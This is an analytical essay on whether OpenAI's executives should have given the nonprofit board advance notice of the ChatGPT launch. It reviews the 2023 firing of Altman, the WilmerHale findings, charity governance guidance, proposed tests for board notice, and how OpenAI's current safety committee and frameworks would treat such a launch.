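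GPT-4 was not ready until the middle of 2022, so this conversation probably took place around the end of that year, close to the ChatGPT launch. The conversation suggests that Altman talked to the board about individual GPT-4 features, at least when they were controversial. That makes his silence about ChatGPT look a little odder, though it also fits his claim that he saw GPT-4 as the important release and ChatGPT as a preview.

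According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, another summary of Hagey's excerpt, Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. Windows Central adds that Altman did not mention the test even though he was "in attendance", apparently at a board meeting. Microsoft ran the test, so the missed review may have been mainly Microsoft's fault, although Mowshowitz writes that Altman allowed it. In February 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", which neither confirms nor rules out a later test with GPT-4.

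The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, has the best evidence because Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described it under oath. In *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Peters (2026) reported her testimony that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No."

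Murati said she then made sure the model went through the review. This conflicts with the version Musk's lawyers put to Schizer, in which Altman released the model without a review. If Murati is right, Altman's statement did not cause OpenAI to skip the review, because she had not relied on it.

Altman told the court that he disagreed with Murati and the other witnesses who had called him untruthful. He and Kwon could have misunderstood each other, and Murati described the difference between them as "misalignment". She now runs a rival company, so she has some reason to criticise him. But she had spoken to both men at the time, and she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive after the board fired him, according to Khaleej Times. She does not seem to have invented the story to justify his removal.

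Altman made this statement to Murati, and the directors learned of it from the memo Sutskever sent them in 2023. Sutskever testified that the screenshots in that part of the memo came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." The directors therefore acted on a second-hand account, though Murati later supported its central claim in her testimony.

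### Silence and false statements

The complaint about ChatGPT and the test in India is that Altman didn't tell the directors about them. He allegedly told the directors or a colleague something untrue about the GPT-4 features and GPT-4 Turbo. On the podcast, Toner accused him of both withholding information and saying untrue things, but with ChatGPT he only withheld information.

False statements damage a board's oversight more than omissions do. Directors who haven't heard about a release can still ask what is coming and require the chief executive to tell them. But if they are falsely told that a safety body has approved a feature, they have a reason to stop asking. A board could reasonably keep a forgetful chief executive and require a weekly email, but that email would be much less useful if the board thought he made things up.

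Silence is deceptive when it is meant to leave someone with a false belief. To show that Altman did this with ChatGPT, his critics would need evidence that he knew the directors expected GPT-4 to come first and chose not to correct them. He had a possible motive, since he wanted to launch before a rival did and an objection from the board could have caused a delay. But he could have kept the plan secret only for the two weeks before the website opened to the public, and no known message suggests that he tried.

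Toner said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, while he "constantly" claimed to have no financial interest in the company. OpenAI replied that it had put the fund in his name temporarily, to get started quickly, and that he had no personal financial interest in it. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* found no public statement in which Altman had claimed to have no financial interest at all, though he had often said that he held no equity. The post acknowledges that he may have made the broader claim in private.

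The most serious alleged falsehood came in October 2023, after Toner published a paper that Altman thought harmful to OpenAI. According to anonymous sources in a New York Times report quoted in the same post, he told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley told them this was "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal's sources described it more mildly, as a "misleading perception" that Altman had left with one director. Mowshowitz considers this alone sufficient reason to fire Altman. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* finds the evidence unconvincing, because the directors have not released the notes they compared and the anonymous sources might include Toner and McCauley.

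Even this may not have started the move against Altman. Toner said on the podcast that the directors "were already talking pretty seriously" about firing him when it happened.

The directors based their case on the incidents as a whole. Toner said that Altman could always give an "innocuous sounding explanation" for any one of them. That is a sensible reason to consider them together. If five incidents each had an independent, even chance of an innocent explanation, the chance that all five were innocent would be one in 32, or about 3%.

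However, that calculation works only if the incidents are independent and nobody picked them because they looked bad. A critic could find five awkward episodes in several years of almost any chief executive's work. In this case, the same few people also supplied most of the evidence. The launch is weak evidence of dishonesty anyway, because a forgetful chief executive would have been about as likely as a dishonest one not to tell the directors beforehand. The conflicting accounts of what OpenAI's lawyer had said are much better evidence about Altman's honesty.

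### What the WilmerHale review found

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing with access to far more evidence than the public has, and OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. The firm found that the firing resulted from "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

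WilmerHale also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, without hearing Altman's side and "without advance notice to key stakeholders". The last criticism was awkward for the directors because they had complained about the lack of notice before ChatGPT. Taylor told reporters the review had nevertheless concluded that they acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero.

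The finding about product safety is consistent with the complaints about skipped or misreported safety reviews, because directors can object to false information about a review without believing that the model is dangerous. Toner had already said that the firing was about trust, and Fortune (2024) reported that she rejected speculation that a technological advance had frightened the board. Her complaint about ChatGPT also didn't depend on thinking the chatbot was unsafe.

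OpenAI did not mention ChatGPT or any other incident in the summary. It did not say whether the directors had good reason to lose trust in Altman, or whether WilmerHale thought he had lied. Toner and McCauley had made that accusation to the firm. In a joint statement carried by Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024), they said they had told the firm's lawyers that nobody should accept "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight".

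Some of the wording is also ambiguous. WilmerHale concluded that the board's November 2023 announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This could mean that Altman had not been candid, or only that the directors had honestly reported what they believed. The phrase "did not mandate removal" probably means that the board was not legally obliged to fire him, as *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* suggests. It leaves open whether firing him was reasonable.

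Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist that OpenAI had not made the full report available to employees, the press or the public. Zilis testified that the firm's failure to share what had really happened worried her "more than anything else" about the aftermath. But companies seldom publish internal investigations, so releasing only a summary is not suspicious in itself. The new directors had just endorsed Altman and had an interest in presenting the findings favourably, but also in avoiding a false statement that a court could later expose. What the summary says is therefore probably accurate, but it doesn't show whether Altman acted properly over ChatGPT.

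### Dishonesty or indifference

The ChatGPT launch is weak evidence that Altman was dishonest. Nobody has identified anything false that he told the directors about it, and his low expectations for the launch are a believable innocent explanation for not telling them beforehand. If he lied to directors or colleagues in 2023, it is somewhat more plausible that he deliberately concealed the launch in 2022, but not telling them would still be an omission rather than a lie.

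Altman's failure to tell the board about the launch suggests indifference to oversight, as Toner herself concluded in her deposition. Brockman and Sutskever apparently didn't tell the outside directors either. If none of the three insiders told them, a shared habit of not thinking about the board is a more likely explanation than a plan by Altman to deceive it.

Altman seems to have been careless with colleagues too. Field reported that in a document dated 30 September 2022, two months before the launch, Murati asked him to bring his concerns to her directly and wrote, "I don't want to find out from others". She was writing about how he managed executives, but the outside directors had much the same complaint about ChatGPT.

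A single oversight during a rushed fortnight would be weak evidence, even of indifference. The test in India matters because Altman allegedly failed to tell the board again, this time about a release that had missed a required review. If this happened after the directors had protested about ChatGPT, he would have known that they minded not being told. The available reports do not date the test precisely enough to establish the order of events.

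## Which product decisions should a nonprofit overseer hear about beforehand?

A nonprofit board that controls a technology company should hear beforehand about any release that reaches a new kind of user or changes a plan the directors have seen. It should vote on very few releases. By that standard, Altman should have emailed the directors about ChatGPT but didn't need their consent. No governance manual for charities contains this standard directly, since few charities release technology. The case for it rests on the general rules in those manuals and on the purpose of OpenAI's board.

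### What the manuals cover

Most guidance starts by dividing decisions between the board and the staff. NCVO's *Delegating decisions*, a guide for British charities, notes that a board stays legally responsible for work it delegates. The Charity Governance Code's *Decision making, risk and control* tells boards to put this division in writing, with clear boundaries.

Wikimedia UK, a charity that supports Wikipedia in Britain, for example, adapted its *Matters reserved for the Board* from guidance by ICSA, a professional body for company secretaries. The document gives the board the final say on moves into "significant new business or geographic areas" and on "any decision likely to have a significant impact on the charity". An OpenAI director could have argued that a free public chatbot was a new area of business. Altman could have replied that DALL-E 2 had already taken the company there,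 and that nobody expected a significant impact. The "significant impact" wording is also so broad that a chief executive could take almost everything or almost nothing to the board, depending on how cautious they were.

Wikimedia UK's list has only two columns, one for the board and one for the chief executive. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, has a middle category in the rules for its own board. Under its *Appendix 3*, the board decides some matters and the chief executive decides most others, but the board wants "early warning or dialogue" on certain issues. It can then decide whether the decision needs its formal approval. That is a good argument for advance notice, because directors can't sensibly choose which launches to vote on if they hear only about the ones an executive has already judged important enough for a vote.

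American guidance focuses more on bad news. In *What Does a Nonprofit Board Need to Know and When?*, Skeet adapts a law firm's checklist for corporate boards into ten matters that a nonprofit board must hear about, including fraud, lawsuits, resignations and data breaches. A product launch could qualify only under the tenth, which covers other material risks to the organisation's reputation or finances. Reporting all ten protects the organisation, but OpenAI's directors also had to consider the public, because a product could harm people even if it only benefited OpenAI.

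Some public bodies have rules that would have covered ChatGPT without anyone having to predict its popularity. Oakland Community College forbids its chief executive from leaving the board unaware of "material or publicly visible internal changes or events". New Zealand's Public Service Commission has a "no surprises" rule that requires the boards of public bodies to tell the responsible minister about issues that may come up in public, "preferably ahead of time or otherwise as soon as possible". If Altman had not told the board before the launch, a similar rule at OpenAI would still have required him to tell it in the first week of December, when ChatGPT was already famous.

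In *Called to Serve*, Pearson gives "Never surprise the board" as the first rule for chief executives. AGB, an association of university governing boards, admits that nobody can always follow it, for example when a campus protest unexpectedly goes viral. But OpenAI could have told its board about the ChatGPT launch beforehand, because it chose the date at least ten days ahead.

None of these rules bound OpenAI, and a community college is a very different organisation. But the rules show that Toner was asking for something ordinary, since many boards with far less at stake expect to hear about public events before the public does.

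### Tests for a release

Terms like "high risk" and "novel" are of little use until a board defines them, and Historic England tells the trustees of heritage charities that they will have to write the definitions themselves. The directors of a company like OpenAI could ask what a release can do, who it is for, how easily the company could reverse it, how it would affect rivals, what legal and public exposure it would create, what personal interests the executives have in it, and whether it departs from an agreed plan.

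The board has the strongest reason to vote on a release when the model has a substantial new capability. Such a model may do harm that no earlier model could, and nobody outside the company has experience of it. Judging that risk is the job of directors whose nonprofit was set up to make AI benefit the public. But a test based only on capability treats a model as equally safe no matter who uses it. Under that test, ChatGPT would have drawn little attention from the board, because its abilities were close to those of models that developers already had.

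Executives should also tell the board before they give a new group of people access to a product. AI companies now often treat access as a separate decision. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) notes that leading companies increasingly restrict who can use their most capable models. Widening access matters too, because a model that is safe enough for programmers may mislead a schoolchild who takes its answers as fact. Requiring notice for each new group is better than setting a threshold number of users, because an executive knows for certain before the launch who will get access but can only forecast how many people will use the product.

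Whether a company can undo a release depends mostly on how it releases the model. OpenAI ran ChatGPT on servers it controlled, so it could switch the chatbot off. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall them, so a board has good reason to insist on a vote first. A service that a company can switch off may still become hard to withdraw, as ChatGPT did once it had paying subscribers.

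Legal and public exposure is the test an ordinary charity board would recognise most easily. If staff expect lawsuits, questions from regulators or hostile press, the directors should hear it from management first. A short warning is usually enough. Requiring a vote on every release that might attract criticism would make the board timid and protect OpenAI's reputation more than the public.

When an executive has a conflict of interest, telling the board beforehand isn't enough, because the executive may gain from the decision. Directors with no stake in it should vote, as OpenAI's did on the Helion energy deal. But disclosure doesn't guarantee a good discussion. Zilis testified that the talks about Helion lacked "candor" and "substance", California Insider reported.

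The last test, departure from a plan, is the easiest to apply because an executive only has to compare what is about to happen with what he last told the board. Grand Rapids Community College's *Communication and Counsel to the Board* similarly requires the president to report changes in the assumptions behind the board's policies. Directors who hear a plan and don't object have accepted that plan, but an executive can't take their silence as approval of a different one.

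This test fits ChatGPT well. OpenAI officials at one point considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, which apparently relies on the same four insiders as Reuters. If the release plan Altman says he discussed with the board resembled this, the directors especially needed to hear that a chatbot on an older model was coming out in November instead.

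### The effect on rivals

A launch can also push competitors to hurry, which OpenAI's founders worried about from early on. Zilis testified that they often discussed how to avoid setting off an arms race, reasoning that people who think AGI may turn out badly should want it to arrive as late as possible.

Toner later argued in print that ChatGPT had had this kind of effect. In October 2023 she, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. They wrote it for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Toner worked. In the summary on CSET's website, they define costly signals as statements or actions that the sender can't back down from without some loss. One of the paper's case studies compares how OpenAI and Anthropic released language models.

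"Decoding Intentions" says that researchers received OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-4's risks well, but that ChatGPT, released about four months earlier, overshadowed it. According to the paper, ChatGPT's success created a sense of urgency at the big technology companies, and competitors tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. Google, for example, set up a "green lane" to get products out faster.

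Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. The authors treated the revenue it gave up as a costly signal. They said the delay showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur", as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

In a paper published a month before the firing, Toner and her co-authors wrote that OpenAI intended ChatGPT as a "relatively inconspicuous" preview, and they presented its effect on other companies as unplanned. They also wrote that GPT-3.5 was already in wide use and that this was presumably why OpenAI hadn't published such detailed safety testing for ChatGPT. The Decoder therefore overstates the criticism when it describes the paper as accusing OpenAI of deliberately fuelling the excitement about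 AI. Toner had already accepted in print most of the facts that Taylor, Summers and Altman would later use to answer her.

Altman objected to the paper mainly because a director had written it. In an email quoted by Futurism, he said "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight", and he thought the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. His worry about a regulator reading the paper was reasonable, but it is irrelevant to whether ChatGPT made rivals hurry.

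The more serious objection is that OpenAI's competitors would have hurried anyway. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a chatbot built on it would probably have alarmed Google just as much. On that view, ChatGPT brought the race forward by three or four months. A few months still matter to someone who shares the founders' wish for more time, but the effect is much smaller than the paper's readers might assume.

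Anthropic is also an awkward example of restraint. It released Claude a few months after ChatGPT, and then needed about three years to catch up with OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah. In early 2026 it narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) quotes the new policy, under which Anthropic promises to delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The change doesn't make the earlier delay insincere, but it suggests that a company can send this kind of signal only while it isn't far behind.

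This hindsight is of limited use for a test that an executive must apply before a launch. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted Google's green lane from a forecast of tens of thousands of users. But if the anonymous accounts are right, executives knew they were hurrying because of a rumour about Anthropic, and they should have expected an actual launch to make rivals hurry too.

If *Decoding Intentions* is right about Claude, OpenAI was racing a company that had decided to wait. A director who knew about the rumour behind the rush could have asked whether it was reliable enough to justify changing the plan, and would have needed only advance notice to do so. Guesses about competitors are too uncertain to support a veto, so on its own this test should lead to notice but not a vote.

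### The case for telling directors less

Chief executives have reason to resist broad notice rules. In *The Best Boards Stay in Their Lane. Here's How*, Herman invents two letters to an advice column, which she says reflect calls she gets every year. In one, a chief executive complains that the board keeps veering into her work. In the other, a director complains that the chief executive gets defensive about operational questions and that the board can't oversee anything "in the dark".

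A notice can turn into an informal request for permission. If one director replies with a worry and another suggests a different date, an executive who meant to inform the board ends up negotiating with it. The *No Surprises Guidance* from Crown Law, New Zealand's government lawyers, asks for particular care in a similar situation, where officials must exercise a power independently of the minister they are keeping informed. A board can reduce the problem by stating that a notice needs no reply and that the launch goes ahead unless the directors call a meeting.

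Delay is a smaller problem than it seems, because emailing the board doesn't hold up a launch. Two directors could delay it by calling a meeting in response, but a board with the power to stop a launch must sometimes be able to use it.

Routine updates should stay off the list. OpenAI's outside directors each had about 13 hours a month for the nonprofit. Reading two five-minute notices a month would take little of that time, but reading forty would take more than three hours, and the directors would soon stop reading them carefully. A chief executive could then hide a launch by reporting it among many routine updates.

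Nonprofit guidance discourages directors from finding things out for themselves. BoardSource's *Board Member Roles and Responsibilities* asks them to "refrain from making special requests of the staff". This is sensible, since employees shouldn't have to answer to six part-time directors individually. It also makes the chief executive more responsible for telling directors what they can't properly ask staff for.

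Companies worry most about leaks that a rival could use. That risk falls as the launch approaches because the rival has less time to respond, but the directors also have less time to act. Telling them about a week ahead would be a fair compromise. It would leave time to call a meeting under OpenAI's 48-hour rule, and a rival that had not already built a chatbot could hardly produce one in seven days.

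Secrecy is a weak excuse in ChatGPT's case, because Microsoft and the team's friends and relatives already knew about it. Telling six directors, who had duties of confidentiality, would not have increased the risk of a leak much.

### Directors with ties to competitors

Three of those six had connections that could have made Altman hesitate. D'Angelo's was probably the most direct, because Quora was already working on Poe. He told Semafor in 2023 that Quora had started building the app in August 2022 and was still developing it when ChatGPT came out. He announced an invitation-only test on 21 December 2022 (Gruber, 2022). Two weeks' warning of a free chatbot from OpenAI would have been useful to Quora. It is not known whether Altman had heard about Poe by then.

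Inflection, Hoffman's company, later released Pi, a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. NECN reported that Hoffman publicly said he left OpenAI's board because he wanted to invest in companies that used its software. But Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) said Altman had insisted that he leave. The article argued that this was a mistake by Altman, because an experienced director with a conflict of interest can be more valuable to a young company than an inexperienced director without one.

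Zilis's tie was to Musk, who had no rival AI company in November 2022, but she had long carried messages between him and OpenAI's leaders. According to Gold's *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*, OpenAI accused her of knowing about his plans for a competitor while she was still a director and before the plans were public. When Musk's new company became widely known in 2023, she decided she had to leave the board. She told a friend she was "bummed" about it, according to Hinchliffe (2026), in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*.

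A chief executive who worried about any of these people had better options than telling nobody. Douglas Chia, a governance specialist at Rutgers Law School, described the usual procedure to Meyer (2023) in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*. The director discloses the conflict, and the board decides whether he should leave the board, give up the other role or step out when the subject comes up. Fortune (2024) reported that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, promised to step out of such discussions when he started his own AI company.

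Chia acknowledged that a director who leaves the room for one discussion still knows everything else. Nell Minow, another specialist Meyer interviewed, doubted that stepping out could work at all for AI, because AI touches "every aspect of operations and strategy". She thought conflicted directors should choose one company or the other. Her view is stricter than Chia's, but it doesn't support keeping directors uninformed either, since a director whose conflict is too serious for him to hear about a chatbot shouldn't be on the board of the company making it.

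Altman seems to have understood this. He pressed Hoffman to leave and later challenged D'Angelo's position too, but he backed Zilis. Brockman testified that other directors had wanted to remove her in 2022 and that he and Altman voted to keep her because "we trusted her to keep the [Musk] conflict under control". After that summer's vote, Altman could hardly have cited the same conflict in November as a reason not to tell her about a launch, and he isn't reported to have done so.

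He could also have told only Toner, McCauley and Hurd, who had no reported ties to a competitor. But a chief executive who chooses which directors to inform can choose the friendly ones, so someone else should decide. At OpenAI that could not have been the chairman, Brockman, because he was also an executive. An outside director or the board's own lawyer would have been a better choice.

The directors had already seen GPT-4, which was still secret, and a director willing to help a competitor could have done far more damage with that knowledge than with a launch date.

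### Four decisions as they looked on 29 November 2022

To make the tests easier to judge, the table applies them to real decisions, using only what OpenAI's executives knew the day before ChatGPT launched. The routine update is text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had released to developers on 28 November. OpenAI had opened DALL-E 2 to everyone in September by dropping its waiting list, and had not yet released GPT-4. The strictest mark in a column determines the outcome.

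| Test | Routine API update | DALL-E 2 opened to all | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capability | No notice | No notice | No notice | Approval |
| New audience or scale | No notice | Notice | Notice | Notice |
| Difficulty of reversal | No notice | No notice | No notice | Notice |
| Effect on rivals | No notice | No notice | Notice | Notice |
| Legal or public exposure | No notice | Notice | Notice | Notice |
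| Executives' conflicts of interest | No notice | No notice | No notice | No notice |
| Departure from a plan the board has seen | No notice | No notice | Notice | No notice |
| **Outcome** | **No notice** | **Notice** | **Notice** | **Approval** |

ChatGPT scores nothing for capability, and on that point OpenAI's defence is strongest and correct. It also scores nothing for reversibility, because OpenAI could have switched it off the next morning. It does score on other grounds. OpenAI put it on a free public website, hurried the launch because of Anthropic, knew it might give false answers so soon after Meta withdrew Galactica, and chose to launch it before GPT-4.

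The marks for rivals and for departure from the plan are the least certain. The mark for rivals depends on anonymous sources, and the mark for departure depends on the board having seen a plan in which GPT-4 or a GPT-4 chatbot came first. If both are wrong, ChatGPT has the same two marks as DALL-E 2, and the board should still be told beforehand.

Many people had used DALL-E 2 through the waiting list, so its capabilities were familiar by September. But ending the waiting list let in anyone who wanted to make pictures, after a summer of arguments about pornography and propaganda. If the directors did not hear about that in advance either, the table has two failures to inform the board instead of one.

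GPT-4 needs a vote because of its capabilities. It also gets a notice mark for reversibility, since OpenAI couldn't easily withdraw it once Microsoft and other customers had built products on it. No executive is known to have had a personal financial interest in any of the four releases, so the conflicts row is empty, though it would have applied to Helion.

### Why an email and not a vote

Notice can be worth giving even when forecasts are low, because even a slim chance of a very large launch can justify a small precaution. The precaution is worth taking when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of such a launch, *B* is the value of the precaution if it happens, and *C* is the burden of taking the precaution.

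The following figures are illustrative, in hours of senior people's time. Writing a one-paragraph email takes 15 minutes, and six outside directors take five minutes each to read it, for a total of 0.75 hours. A 1% chance of a leak that would take 50 hours to deal with adds an expected 0.5 hours, bringing the total to 1.25. If the launch turns out to be huge, having warned the directors saves 100 hours, because they have already asked their first questions and nobody has to repair their trust.

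With a 2% chance of a huge launch, the email's expected benefit is 2 hours, so it is worth sending. The same is true whenever the chance is above 1.25%.

A vote takes more time than an email. Staff spend 10 hours preparing papers, and nine directors spend two hours each reading and discussing them. Including the same leak risk, that comes to 28.5 hours. Suppose that for a huge launch a vote is worth 200 hours, twice as much as an email. At a 2% chance of a huge launch, the expected benefit is only 4 hours. The chance would have to be above 14% before the vote made sense, and hardly anyone at OpenAI would have put it that high.

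The answer changes if *B* is much larger. Someone who thinks a runaway launch could start a dangerous race might value a vote in that case at 2,000 hours, or think its value can't be measured in hours. At 2,000 hours, even a 2% chance is worth 40 hours, and the vote is the better choice. The disagreement is then about the size of *B*, which this calculation can't settle.

### Where people would still differ

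If the board had to vote on any release that might make rivals hurry, including ChatGPT, it would be voting on nearly everything a leading AI company does. Directors who spend three hours a week on the job would become the managers of the release schedule. A reader who accepts *Decoding Intentions* in full could still reasonably want the board to hold those votes.

A board that hears about releases on Twitter can't tell whether its chief executive is careful or just lucky. People who think a board's main job is to choose the chief executive could still accept notice for GPT-4 and none for ChatGPT, on the ground that directors who trust Altman don't need the email and directors who don't trust him should replace him. That view is coherent for an ordinary startup, but at OpenAI it leaves the directors with very little to base their trust on.

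It also matters who fills in the table. Skeet lets the executive director decide how quickly to report a matter, after consulting a lawyer or the board's chair. At OpenAI, the executives would have been assessing their own launch, and in November 2022 they might in good faith have marked ChatGPT "no notice" on every test. Tests based on plain facts, such as whether the public can use the product or whether the launch order has changed, are harder to mark generously than tests that require judgement. A board could require notice based on those two tests alone and leave the rest to the chief executive's discretion. This rule would miss some releases that matter, but it would have covered ChatGPT.

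## Would OpenAI's present rules put such a launch before its overseers?

OpenAI's present rules probably would not put such a launch before its overseers in advance. OpenAI now has a committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee, that can hold back a release. It had no such committee in 2022. But management has promised to brief the committee only on "major" model releases, and on 29 November 2022 few people at OpenAI would have called ChatGPT major. The committee could still stop the launch if it heard about it some other way.

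When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee that May, it was an advisory body of four directors, chaired by Taylor and including Altman. OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee in September 2024, and *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) does not list Altman as a member. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. D'Angelo stayed on and was the only member of the new committee who had been a director when ChatGPT launched.

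Other rules affect launches. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure on conditions, some of which concern the committee. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding when a powerful model is safe to release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, describes the checks on a model between training and release. The company is also developing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about how risky a system is.

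The table applies these rules to ChatGPT as executives saw it the day before the launch, on the assumption that GPT-3.5 had already gone through today's checks when developers got access to it in March 2022.

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Would ChatGPT count? | When directors hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee briefings (2024) | A "major" model release | Apparently management | Probably not | Before release if major, otherwise in later reports |
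| State agreements (2025) | Company actions "relating to safety and security" | The committee | Unclear | No set time |
| Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Dangerous capabilities, or a change that outdates earlier safety reports | OpenAI's leadership | Probably not | No set time |
| *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) | A model moving to staff use or public release | OpenAI's own safety review | Probably | No set time |
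| Safety cases (September 2026) | A frontier training run | Not stated | No | No set time |

### What counts as a major release

Under the September 2024 arrangement, the company's leadership briefs the committee on "safety evaluations for major model releases". OpenAI did not define "major" in that post. OpenAI (2025), an update on the company's voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, uses the word again without defining it or explaining who decides whether a release is major. Since management gives the briefings, it presumably chooses what they cover. In 2022, that choice would have belonged to the same executives who expected ChatGPT to attract tens of thousands of users.

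They could also have argued that ChatGPT wasn't a model release, since GPT-3.5 was already available. This argument has a weakness, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further for dialogue. But even if ChatGPT counted as a model release, someone would still have to consider it a major one.

The committee's power to delay releases seems wider than its right to be told about them. In the 2024 post, OpenAI gave the committee and the full board oversight of "model launches", without limiting it to major ones, and let them delay a release until their safety concerns were addressed. The Paris update is narrower and describes oversight of major releases only. Under the 2024 wording, a director who learned of a small launch could probably object to it, but that wouldn't address Toner's complaint that she hadn't known about the ChatGPT launch beforehand.

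OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports on current and future models and on monitoring after release, so it would have heard about ChatGPT eventually. Depending on how often those reports come, the directors might have received one in December 2022, when newspapers were already covering ChatGPT.

The only release OpenAI discusses in the post is o1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. The committee reviewed the criteria for launching it and the results of its safety tests. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, four days before the post, and the board set out the committee's powers in a resolution dated 15 September. The committee already existed as an advisory body, so it may well have reviewed o1 before the preview came out, but OpenAI did not say when the review took place.

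### What Delaware and California secured

The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI confirms that the committee can order safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a release meets the company's own risk thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among its conditions. ChatGPT was clearly an AI system, so an executive could not avoid this power by arguing that the model was already on sale.

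California also required a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That right is the best argument that today's rules would have brought ChatGPT to directors before its launch, because the committee can't approve a launch it hasn't heard about. The argument depends on whether the launch counts as a safety matter. A director could say that it obviously does, since staff spent two weeks trying to break the chatbot before its release. An executive could answer that a new website for an existing model is a commercial decision, and that the safety questions were settled in March.

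The contract or the September 2024 resolution might answer this, but OpenAI has published neither. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked for both and complains that nobody outside OpenAI knows how it interprets "safety and security". If either contains a clear rule on new products, ChatGPT might count after all.

Calling a launch commercial could also change how directors weigh it, not only whether they hear about it. On safety and security issues, the for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission, while on other matters they may also consider shareholders' financial interests.

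Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He has the right to attend all the company's board and committee meetings and to receive whatever it regularly sends its directors, along with anything else it sends them about safety. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted him as the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, so telling that board about a launch would have informed nearly all the nonprofit's directors.

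But Kolter has a right to see only what those other directors see. In 2022 management apparently told none of the outside directors about ChatGPT. If it did the same today, there would be nothing to pass on to Kolter, and OpenAI would still comply with this part of the agreement.

The attorneys general required notice of some decisions, but neither state's published conditions give directors a right to advance notice of product launches. California must get at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission or a headquarters move out of the state. OpenAI must also tell California in advance about material changes to the committee's authority. The negotiators were dealing with a restructuring and may not have had launches like ChatGPT in mind, but they could easily have included a line about new public products among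 the 20 or so conditions.

### The Preparedness Framework

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's committee "provides oversight of these decisions". That description would still be accurate if leadership told the committee about a decision afterwards. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI did not revise the framework between April 2025 and September 2026, although it announced in August 2026 that it would.

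The framework covers a few very serious risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-3.5 was far below both levels.

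The framework can still cover a new product built on an old model. OpenAI has to test an existing model again if it significantly changes how it deploys the model, for instance by letting customers fine-tune it or by adding significant features, and the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. Opening a free chat page to the public looks like a significant change in deployment, but it would hardly have affected a report on whether GPT-3.5 could help someone build a weapon, so that report would still have applied. The framework does not track the risks people raised about ChatGPT, such as confident false answers and users mistaking it for a person.

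Revising the framework might not help. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considers its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. That is a good reason to rewrite it, but such systems are far more capable than GPT-3.5. A rewrite that addressed only this problem would not put the launch of the next harmless-looking chatbot before OpenAI's overseers.

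### The November 2026 review stages

Of OpenAI's present rules, the stages in its *Managing frontier AI risk* come closest to covering a launch like ChatGPT's. The stages are research, use by employees, and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

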